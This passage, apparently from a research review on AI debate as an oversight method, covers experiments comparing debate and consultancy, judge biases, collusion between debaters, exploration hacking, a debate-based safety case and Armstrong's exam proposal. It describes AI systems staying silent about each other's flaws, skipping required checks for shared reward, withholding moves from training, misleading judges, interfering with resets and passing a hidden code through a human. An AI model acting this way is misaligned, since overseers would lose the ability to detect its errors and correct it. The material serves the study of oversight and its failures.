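Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' persuasiveness without training them. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They also used weaker debaters, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. They then ranked the debaters by how often they won in a tournament. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

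Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge in this comparison, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, so a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it disagrees only with wrong answers. A judge that always agrees is right 50% of the time. Accuracy therefore fell in consultancy partly because the judge accepted a lone consultant's answer almost regardless of the argument. This doesn't explain why accuracy rose in debates, where the judge couldn't agree with both sides.

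*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested a wider range of questions, taking 128 from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When only the debaters could see a source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with Gemma 7B. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one.

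Judges were again slightly more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made a debater win more often but did not clearly improve the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because such selection is meant to imitate training.

Their results also show how a judge can reinforce a model's mistakes. When the consultant chose which answer to defend, the judge was about as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In debates where one side chose its answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

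Unlike those two studies, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on earlier human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with every consultant. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions about stories it couldn't read. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, but their training didn't make the judge more accurate.

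After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tactics that worked on the judge used to train them, while the debaters had learned to make arguments that persuaded other judges too.

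This is the best evidence among the three studies that an opponent discourages manipulation, but the opponent doesn't seem to have done so by exposing anything. In double consultancy, where the two advocates can't rebut each other, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debates. Single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. The judges benefited from comparing two cases, so these experiments barely tested the safeguard that Irving and colleagues describe.

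### When a critic helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on code, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to reveal. A model stronger than the judge proposed a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer explained its solution without a critic. Both formats also had a shorter version. The short debate ended after the critic's opening, and in the short consultancy the judge saw only the solution.

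Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Debate | Short debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
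| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
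| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate helped in five of the eight combinations: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. On code and logic, most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. This matters for training, where approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

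Elasky and colleagues report that rebuttals added almost nothing on the code and logic pairs that benefited from debate. The judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, and the critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement.

On mathematics, the judge did worse with a lone adviser. With all three pairs, it did better when it saw only the solution than when the proposer also explained it. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that full consultancy led the less capable judges into far more false agreement than debate or the solution alone. The consultants were explaining their own answers and had not been told to defend a falsehood, so a model can talk a judge into an error without being instructed to deceive. Debate's lead over consultancy is also less impressive when compared with the solution alone. For gpt-oss on mathematics,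 the judge scores 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with only the solution.

In the paper on code and logic, the judges that benefited from a critic nearly always checked the solution themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge on code checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

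Even the better judges may have relied too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics get the harder problems wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic. The high checking rates don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts. A judge like this does well with a sincere critic, but a critic that had learned to exploit its trust could easily mislead it.

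The experiment can't show whether that would happen. One commenter called the format "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree and no model was trained to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they planned to train models in both cooperative and zero-sum versions. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate by rewarding judges who approve and reject in balanced numbers. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy also improved in the five successful combinations. The gains were about 11 percentage points on logic, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

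### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studies belief bias using claims about COVID-19. Questions about obscure stories or programming puzzles reveal little about this bias, since few judges care about the answers. The participants were 34 people in the United States with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether claims were true before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which argued from supplied scientific sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

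| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about the same amount for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the 4.7-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

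The main danger in the consultancies was that judges changed their minds too readily. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Belief bias would have helped these judges keep their correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected fewer wrong answers when human judges were more confident in them at the start. It corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the strongly held wrong answers, though the difference from debate was not statistically significant. A debater who defends the judge's existing opinion can protect a true belief, but can also give a mistaken judge reasons not to change their mind.

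The study is a milder test of belief bias than its subject suggests. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as people with mainstream views, so a person's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim wrong. GPT-4o was also not trained to win these debates, and both sides relied mostly on evidence and rarely appealed to emotion.

### How far AI judges resemble people

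Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would use AI judges for most training debates. This is safe only if the AI judge doesn't have weaknesses that people lack, since debaters will learn to exploit the judge that rewards them.

Rahman and colleagues reran the same debates with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the human judges 70.1%, but GPT-4o and the humans reached the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so they shared some errors. In consultancies they agreed 52.2% of the time, barely more than chance. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the same arguments persuade both.

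Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants' age, politics and views on COVID-19. Its accuracy in debates rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona, well above the participants' own accuracy. Its agreement with the participants, at 66.1%, did not improve.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had language models rate more than 600 debate speeches that people had already rated. Larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but overall they judged quite differently from people. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges often favoured an answer because of the order in which the answers appeared, and did so more in debates than in other formats. They also suspect that Gemini judges preferred arguments written by Gemini models.

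Developers can reduce some of these biases by randomising the order of the answers or limiting the length of speeches, but unknown biases are harder to deal with. Arnesen and colleagues' comparison of two judges suggests checking for them by showing a debater's arguments to judges that had no part in its training. If the arguments persuade only the original judge, the debater has probably learned to exploit it. Arguments that also persuade the new judges may be good, or they may exploit a weakness that all the judges share.

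### A judge who lacks the concepts

A more basic objection is that even an unbiased judge may be unable to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, but the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean.

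Their first reply is that the judge can sometimes check an inference without understanding its terms. They give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics:

1. A forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. Therefore there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

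If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice rejects the fourth, the judge can see that she is wrong. She can't avoid defeat by rejecting the earlier statements one after another, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. The method works only if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

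They admit that this reply doesn't cover much of what experts know. People routinely reason with complex concepts that they can't reduce to formal rules. An argument may also depend on a method the judge doesn't know, such as statistics when the judge doesn't understand probability. The debater then has to persuade the judge that the method is sound before using it, which may be impossible.

Newer experiments partly support the idea that judges can check more than they can work out. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, but it scored 0.906 when judging debates about solutions to them, because it could compare a proposed rule with the examples in the puzzle. The weakest judges got no such benefit. Elasky and colleagues report that these judges mostly summarised the arguments and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried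 to check one. Even when a critic directs a judge to the right step, the judge must be able to check it.

Irving and colleagues also reply that answers nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use anyway, so losing them could be acceptable. Whether it is depends on how debate fails when a question is beyond the judge. If the debaters admit that the judge can't settle it, that does little harm. But if one of them wins with an argument that only sounds expert, the judge has no way to tell, and Irving and colleagues warn that such successful lies "could be disastrous."

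## Collusion between debaters

Debate relies mainly on the opponent's objections to protect against stalling, selective evidence and manipulation, and collusion removes that protection. Debaters collude when each knows of a fault in the other's case and could show it to the judge, but keeps quiet because both gain from the silence. This can happen without an explicit agreement if each debater learns that it gains nothing by exposing the other.

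A judge can't recognise collusion from silence alone, because debaters can fail to object for other reasons:

| What is happening | Is there a flaw? | Does the opponent know? | Why nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | No | – | There is nothing to report |
| Shared error | Yes | No | Both debaters overlook it |
| Conformity | Yes | Often, at first | A debater gives way because the other disagrees |
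| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Both debaters gain from silence |

The 2018 proposal lets both debaters give the same answer, so agreement isn't suspicious in itself. If Alice and Bob both say "Alaska" because it is the best destination, the debate has worked.

### Giving up a right answer to agree

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied a cooperative discussion, also called debate, that has no judge or winner. Three language models answer a question, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. The majority answer becomes the group's answer. The researchers formed ten groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all far weaker than current models.

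Discussion produced lower accuracy than a vote on the models' initial answers in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on exam questions from many subjects, and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models answering exam questions. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it.

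Models that abandoned right answers when other debaters disagreed were conforming rather than colluding, because they gained nothing by giving way. In a further test, Wynn and colleagues told each model that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximise its total. The models abandoned right answers about as often as they had without the payoff, and in many cases more often. Some may have been persuaded, since they were instructed to use the others' reasoning as advice and a bad argument can be convincing.

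Conformity could still weaken a debate, because a debater that tends to agree with others may drop a valid objection even when the scoring rewards it for objecting. But this experiment only described the reward in a sentence in the prompt, and training a model to win debates might reduce this tendency to agree.

### When both debaters gain from silence

Whether collusion pays depends on the scoring. As an illustration, suppose Alice and Bob give different answers, each answer hides a flaw, and each debater knows the other's flaw. Exposing a flaw earns the exposer 1 point and costs the other debater 1 point. The table lists Alice's payoff first:

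| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes Alice's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Alice exposes Bob's flaw** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alice does better by exposing Bob's flaw, whatever he does. If he stays silent about hers, she gets 1 instead of 0, and if he exposes it, she gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for Bob, so the judge hears about both flaws.

Now suppose the developer gives each debater a 2-point bonus when the judge finds no fault in either answer. Each debater then gets 2 points if both stay silent, and the other payoffs stay the same. If Bob stays silent, Alice gets 2 points by staying silent too and only 1 by exposing him. Mutual silence is now an equilibrium in which both flaws go unreported.

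Mutual exposure remains an equilibrium too, because a debater who stays silent while the other exposes loses a point. Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. With a bonus of 2, silence is better for her if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to stay silent. With a bonus of 10, that threshold falls to 10%. With a bonus below 1, silence is never the better choice.

A developer might want to give both debaters a bonus for honesty because, under zero-sum scoring, two debaters who both give a true answer get 0 each, the same as two who hide the flaws in each other's arguments. Irving and colleagues considered such a bonus but concluded that it would make debate less safe. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collect the bonus by telling lies that sound consistent.

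Kovařík and Carey give the same warning about rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good. They add that punishing both for an inconclusive debate can have a similar effect. Suppose a debater loses 1 point for losing the debate, but both lose 2 if the judge can't choose a winner. Alice has already exposed the flaw in Bob's answer. If Bob exposes the flaw in hers, the judge can't choose between the two answers and both debaters lose 2 points. If he says nothing, he loses only 1. He therefore keeps quiet, and Alice's flawed answer wins.

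Rewards can unintentionally discourage AI agents from checking each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two agents complete tasks and check each other's work over ten rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Both agents earn 10 points whenever either of them correctly judges whether the work was right. The work was right 87% of the time, so accepting it without reading the log earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earned 1.3. Before any corrective training, both agents accepted each other's unchecked work in 65% of rounds.

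Punishing agents for accepting faulty work is an unreliable fix. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting faulty work would have to exceed about 11 points to make rejection worthwhile. If the work were right 99% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 196 points. Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depended on evidence. Agents lost a point for accepting work without the log, lost nothing for rejecting it without the log, and earned a point for a correct verdict based on the log. This cut mutual acceptance of unchecked work to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks.

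Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, but most of the accepted work was correct, and neither agent stood to gain by exposing the other. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn from a shared reward to skip checks, but not that they would hide faults they had found.

### Why repetition doesn't help in a zero-sum game

Debaters meet many times during training, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in many games. Suppose Alice and Bob play 100 debates with the bonus of 2, and Bob will expose Alice in every later debate if she exposes him. If she does, she gets 1 instead of 2 in the current debate and gives up 2 in each later one, so the threat deters her.

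Without the bonus, the same threat doesn't deter Alice. She gains a point by exposing Bob, and in the mutual exposure that follows she scores 0 per debate, the same as under mutual silence. Irving and colleagues argue more generally that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play if every debate is zero-sum. Whatever Alice gains over the whole series, Bob loses, so no arrangement can leave both better off than treating each debate separately.

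The argument assumes that the debaters care only about their scores, that each can find and demonstrate the other's flaws, and that training finds the best strategy. Collusion doesn't lower the pair's average score, which is 0 whether they always spare or always expose each other, so a small benefit from outside the debate could be enough to make them collude.

Suppose Alice and Bob each value an unreported flaw at 0.05 points for some outside reason, and expect to meet about 100 more times without knowing which debate will be the last. Staying silent is worth about 5 points to Alice. If she exposes Bob, she gains 1 point once, but he then exposes her in every later debate and the outside benefit stops. If neither could remember earlier debates, she would stay silent only if the outside benefit were worth more than 1 point per debate.

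### Shared blind spots

Using the same model for both debaters keeps them evenly matched, but if Bob is a copy of Alice, he is likely to overlook the same flaws she does. Zero-sum scoring can't help, since Bob can't earn a point for a flaw he doesn't see. Although this is shared error and not collusion, the judge hears no objection in either case.

Different models can have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models that share a developer or a basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. If this continues, a second model will become less useful as a check as people come to depend on it more.

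Copies may also be able to predict each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses players who can base their choices on information about one another, which can make cooperation rational where standard game theory predicts none. In the zero-sum example, a debater that expects its copy to do whatever it does has no reason to expose a flaw, because each debater scores 0 whether both stay silent or both expose flaws. Training can still distinguish silence from exposure, because copies don't always act alike, and one that exposes a flaw while the other stays silent earns the point.

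### Outside goals and moves that training never tries

A debater may also have a goal other than a high score. In the model by Holland and colleagues, for example, a debater slants its evidence on a side question without losing the debate. Two debaters could also share an outside goal that they can advance by staying silent. Such a goal has the same effect as the bonus in the earlier example, except that the developer didn't create it and can't remove it by changing the score.

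Training should work against collusion, because it rewards a debater for exposing its opponent, whatever the debater's goals are. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. If both debaters stay silent in every debate, the reward is always 0 and training has no better result to learn from. If a debater has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing its opponent in each debate, the chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 debates is about 10%.

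Debaters may fail to try a move by accident, for example because they have become honest and lost the ability to point out lies. A model might also avoid a move deliberately so that training won't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can do this when trained to, and that monitoring can detect simple cases.

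### A safety case that depends on exploration

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate. It then works in an offline datacentre, which sends back a research paper after each run and is reset. The argument rests on four claims:

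1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Collusion would contradict the first claim, since a colluding debater in a zero-sum game could score more by speaking up. The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee rather than a separate definition of collusion or scheming. This guarantee is evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards by leaving some strategies untried.

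One suggested test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If he was holding back, he should start winning more often. If her reward hardly changes, that is some evidence that neither was holding back, but the test is inconclusive if Bob also holds back during the extra training. Another suggestion is to use the best of many attempts by a trusted model as a minimum for how much a debater should be able to improve through exploration.

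Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to obtain robust exploration guarantees and call this a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but describe this view as "mostly a hunch". There is also no proof that ordinary training could find the equilibrium in a realistic amount of time.

Even a successful guarantee could still allow rare collusion, because the first claim is only about an approximate equilibrium. Suppose one debate in a hundred contains a flaw that the opponent could expose to gain a point. A debater that never exposed these flaws would score only 0.01 less on average than one that always did, and developers might not notice the difference.

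The third claim relies on debating every answer and action during use and regularly retraining the system with the same reward. This addresses changes in behaviour after the original training. But if the debaters have already stopped reporting each other's faults, they could stay silent in the new debates too.

Developers check each finished paper more thoroughly. They train a version of the model to assess the paper, run several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a fault, three debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time. If every miss came from a blind spot shared by all the debaters, the figure would still be 10%.

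For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chose its remaining errors to do as much damage as possible. Suppose it takes 20 bad actions to sabotage a project, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%. That gives about five bad actions per run, which is too few, but four runs would be enough if bad actions from different runs could add up. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without any communication because they are the same system.

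Buhl and colleagues also consider collusion with the judge. The model that stands in for human judges might help the system in training by deliberately misrepresenting what people would say. They would look for evidence that the judge model can't do this, but they don't know whether such evidence would be available for very capable judges.

The argument applies only where a few errors can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues conclude that even there it "is not strong with current techniques". Elasky and colleagues say that their experiments test only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal, which is a narrower prerequisite.

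### Collusion as a failure shared with other methods

Developers could combine debate with other safety methods, but this helps only if the methods fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten still fail together 10% of the time.

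Dung and Mai compare seven methods on seven possible causes of failure. They judge debate vulnerable to five of these and call collusion "a clear failure mode". The other four are:

- very high or suddenly increasing AI capability
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour
- tasks whose results are about as hard to evaluate as to produce
- dangerous generalisation from training to new situations

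They are unsure whether debate would be too expensive for developers to adopt. In their comparison, debate's one clear strength is that it resists deceptive alignment, where a system pretends to share its developers' goals.

That strength depends on the debaters not colluding. Dung and Mai base it on proofs that honest strategies can win, but an honest strategy only exposes a deceptive system if the opponent uses it. Two deceptive debaters with the same goal could both keep quiet about each other's deception. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, a way of reading and changing a model's internal states, because this method doesn't depend on one AI system reporting another. They describe their analysis as exploratory and don't estimate how likely collusion is.

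### Countermeasures

Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic with strictly opposed rewards. Reward hacking decreased, so the critic must have reported at least some of the solver's errors, but the experiment doesn't show how many it recognised and left out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also proves that making debaters opponents can be worse than having them cooperate when the aim is to learn from their debate. If a developer lets them cooperate for this reason, both debaters could again gain by staying silent about errors.

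Correcting the rewards later may not be enough to stop collusion. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a version of the game with work logs that are too long to send. After pairs of agents had begun to accept each other's unchecked work, he told them that rewards had stopped. Depending on the model, they still accepted unchecked work in 56%, 97% or 100% of rounds. When the agents saw only a lower score, with no explanation, a 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect.

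Training debaters separately should reduce the number of blind spots they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that using different model families makes errors less correlated but doesn't remove the blind spot. Its test pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test can't catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

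Replacing a colluding agent with a different model doesn't necessarily end the collusion. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a model from another family and kept the rewards in place, mutual acceptance of unchecked work returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The newcomers rejected unchecked work at first, but most learned from the rewards to accept it. Without rewards, newcomers of the same model as their partner never accepted unchecked work, although the partner often continued to.

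Erasing memory worked better. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories and ended the rewards, mutual acceptance stopped in every case. Removing only part of the memory, such as the agents' private notes, usually did not stop it. Separate debates need little shared memory, so erasing it should disrupt them less than it would disrupt long projects. Erasure would prevent a debater from retaliating for being exposed earlier, but it would not undo a habit the model had learned in training.

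Developers can also test for collusion directly by planting a known flaw in one debater's answer and checking whether the opponent reports it. If the opponent doesn't, developers can ask the same model to find the flaw outside a debate, where it has no other debater to protect. If the model finds the flaw there, it was probably able but unwilling to report it in the debate, whereas if it misses the flaw again, it is more likely unable to detect it.

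Cahyono tried a version of this test by letting the agents send complete logs and planting faulty work in one agent's tasks. Agents that had been accepting unchecked work now accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces across the three models. They had been ignoring a rule they couldn't satisfy, but they didn't protect faulty work once they could see the faults. These agents weren't competing before a judge, so the result may not carry over to debaters trained to win.

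A planted-flaw test needs many examples to reveal rare collusion. If a debater reports all 300 randomly chosen flaws, developers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. They can't assume the same for subtler flaws, or for a debater that recognises the test and behaves differently in real debates.

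## Exams as a measure of the judge's understanding

Besides testing the debaters with a planted flaw, developers can test the judge by comparing what the judge knows before and after a debate. If the judge changes sides but can't answer any more questions about the subject than before, something other than the debaters' reasons may have changed the verdict.

Kovařík and Carey took this idea from Stuart Armstrong's *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). In his proposal, a single AI teaches a person, without a debate, and gets a reward if the person can then answer a question drawn at random from a vast set.

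### True answers that nobody understands

Armstrong thinks it is fairly easy, in principle, to get the truth out of an AI, because developers can make it report some formal property of its model. But a true report may still mislead people or be incomprehensible to them. An AI could truthfully report that a strategy will lower the incidence of cancer, but omit that this is only because everyone will be dead. It could also report that the ratios of certain proteins will rise in proportion to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which people wouldn't understand.

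Armstrong wanted a way to reward an AI for making people understand. In *Humans as a truth channel* (2017), written five days before the exam proposal, he used a person as the link between two AIs. The first AI gives the person some facts, and the person passes them on to the second. If the facts arrive intact, the person has presumably understood them. But Armstrong saw that this scheme fails, because people can relay a message without understanding it. The second AI would also have an incentive to extract everything the person knew and work out the message for itself.

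The exam keeps both AIs but gives the second one much less to work with:

1. Developers assemble a very large set of yes-or-no questions, each with a formal definition.
2. Both AIs start with the same beliefs, the prior P. The first AI, the teacher, then receives extra evidence and updates its beliefs to P′.
3. The teacher talks to the person and tries to convey P′.
4. With a small probability ε, an exam follows, and chance picks one question from the set.
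5. The second AI rewrites the question in terms the person is likely to understand. It knows only P and can't see, hear or talk to the person.
6. The person answers yes or no. If the answer is right, both AIs get a reward.

Armstrong concedes that exams don't capture everything about understanding, but he doubts that anyone can understand a subject better and still be unable to answer any new questions about it.

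### What each rule prevents

Suppose the questions are about whether tomorrow will be warmer than usual in each of thousands of places. The teacher has seen the forecast and the second AI hasn't.

If the teacher knew the exam question would be about Lisbon, it could tell the person to answer "yes" and teach nothing else. It therefore has to finish teaching before the question is chosen at random.

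The second AI explains the questions to the person, because the formal version of a question may be unreadable, perhaps a list of coordinates and thresholds. Armstrong compares it to an invigilator who clarifies the wording of an exam paper. If the second AI knew the forecast, it could reveal the answer in its explanation. If it could talk at length with the person, it could extract the forecast, work out the answer and tell the person what to say.

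Each question starts with "yes" and "no" about equally likely, so that the second AI has nothing useful to leak. If the prior made "yes" 90% likely, the second AI could hint at this, and the person would be right 90% of the time without learning anything from the teacher. Starting near 50-50 also means a little evidence can push the answer either way, so the teacher's evidence matters.

Even questions that start at 50-50 can all turn out to have the same answer. In a heatwave, every answer might be "yes", and the teacher could tell the person to say "yes" to everything. The set therefore includes every question's negation, such as whether Lisbon will be no warmer than usual. Half of the correct answers are then "no", and the person has to know at least that it will be hot. In Armstrong's own example, 99% of the answers are "no", so a person who always says "no" scores 99%. Adding the negations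 lowers that score to 50%.

Holding an exam after every conversation would be slow, so *Humans as a truth channel* suggests a surprise exam after about one in a thousand. The teacher must not be able to tell which conversations will end in an exam, or it would teach properly only in those. Rare exams also make training slower, because ten thousand conversations would produce only about ten answers from which to work out which explanations had helped.

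### Why memorising answers fails

With only a few questions in the set, the teacher could make the person memorise the answers. With a billion, this is hopeless. Suppose the person has learnt 1,000 answers and guesses the rest. The chance that the exam uses one of the 1,000 is one in a million, so the person's accuracy is

0.000001 × 100% + 0.999999 × 50% = 50.00005%.

A cleverer scheme does only slightly better. The two AIs could agree in advance to sort the questions into 1,000 groups of a million, and the person could memorise the more common answer in each group. The second AI would then only have to say which group a question belongs to. If the answers were unrelated to one another, the person would score about 50.04% on average, because that is how often the more common answer in a group would be right.

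Memorising helps only when a few facts determine many answers, as the heatwave does. The person could then learn those facts in an ordinary way, which is what Armstrong wants, or in a form they don't understand.

### A code in the memory palace

One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a way to cheat. The teacher compresses its advice into a short string and has the person memorise the string using a memory palace, which means picturing objects placed around a familiar building. The second AI then uses the string to answer the question.

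Armstrong replied that the second AI gets no information from the person, so it would have to explain how to use a string it had never seen. The commenter thought it could do this by turning the question about proteins and electronegativity into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". The person would look at the imagined object and answer correctly without knowing what the original question was about.

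Armstrong accepted that this could work if the person was able and willing to do it. He called it brittle, since both AIs have to know the exact sequence of objects, and suggested that developers might break the code by making the AIs less certain about each other. He said it was a big unknown whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding with more than a billion questions. Another commenter asked why the teacher wouldn't just give the person a compressed table of answers. Armstrong replied that a human mind has to run the table, and that understanding helps people do that.

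These replies rely on the limits of human memory, and nobody has tested how well a code would do against an honest explanation. The rules allow each AI to use a code.

### Where the questions come from

Another objection is that suitable questions may hardly exist. They have to be easy for a machine to generate in huge numbers, incomprehensible to people at first, and yet possible to explain. The commenter who raised this could think only of questions that meet the first two conditions, such as whether the 2,356th parameter of a system described by a huge table of numbers will exceed 21.783 after a certain time. No explanation would make that question meaningful. Armstrong didn't answer this objection in the discussion. The same commenter noted that the proposal seems to assume a separate safeguard that stops the AI from altering the person's mind in some terrible way.

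If the exam questions cover everything the AI knows, most of them will be of no interest to people, and a high score won't show that the person has learnt what matters most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. One suggestion in the discussion was to have a third AI write questions and reward it when the teacher can answer them and the person can't, though the reward would need adjusting to keep the questions from becoming impossible.

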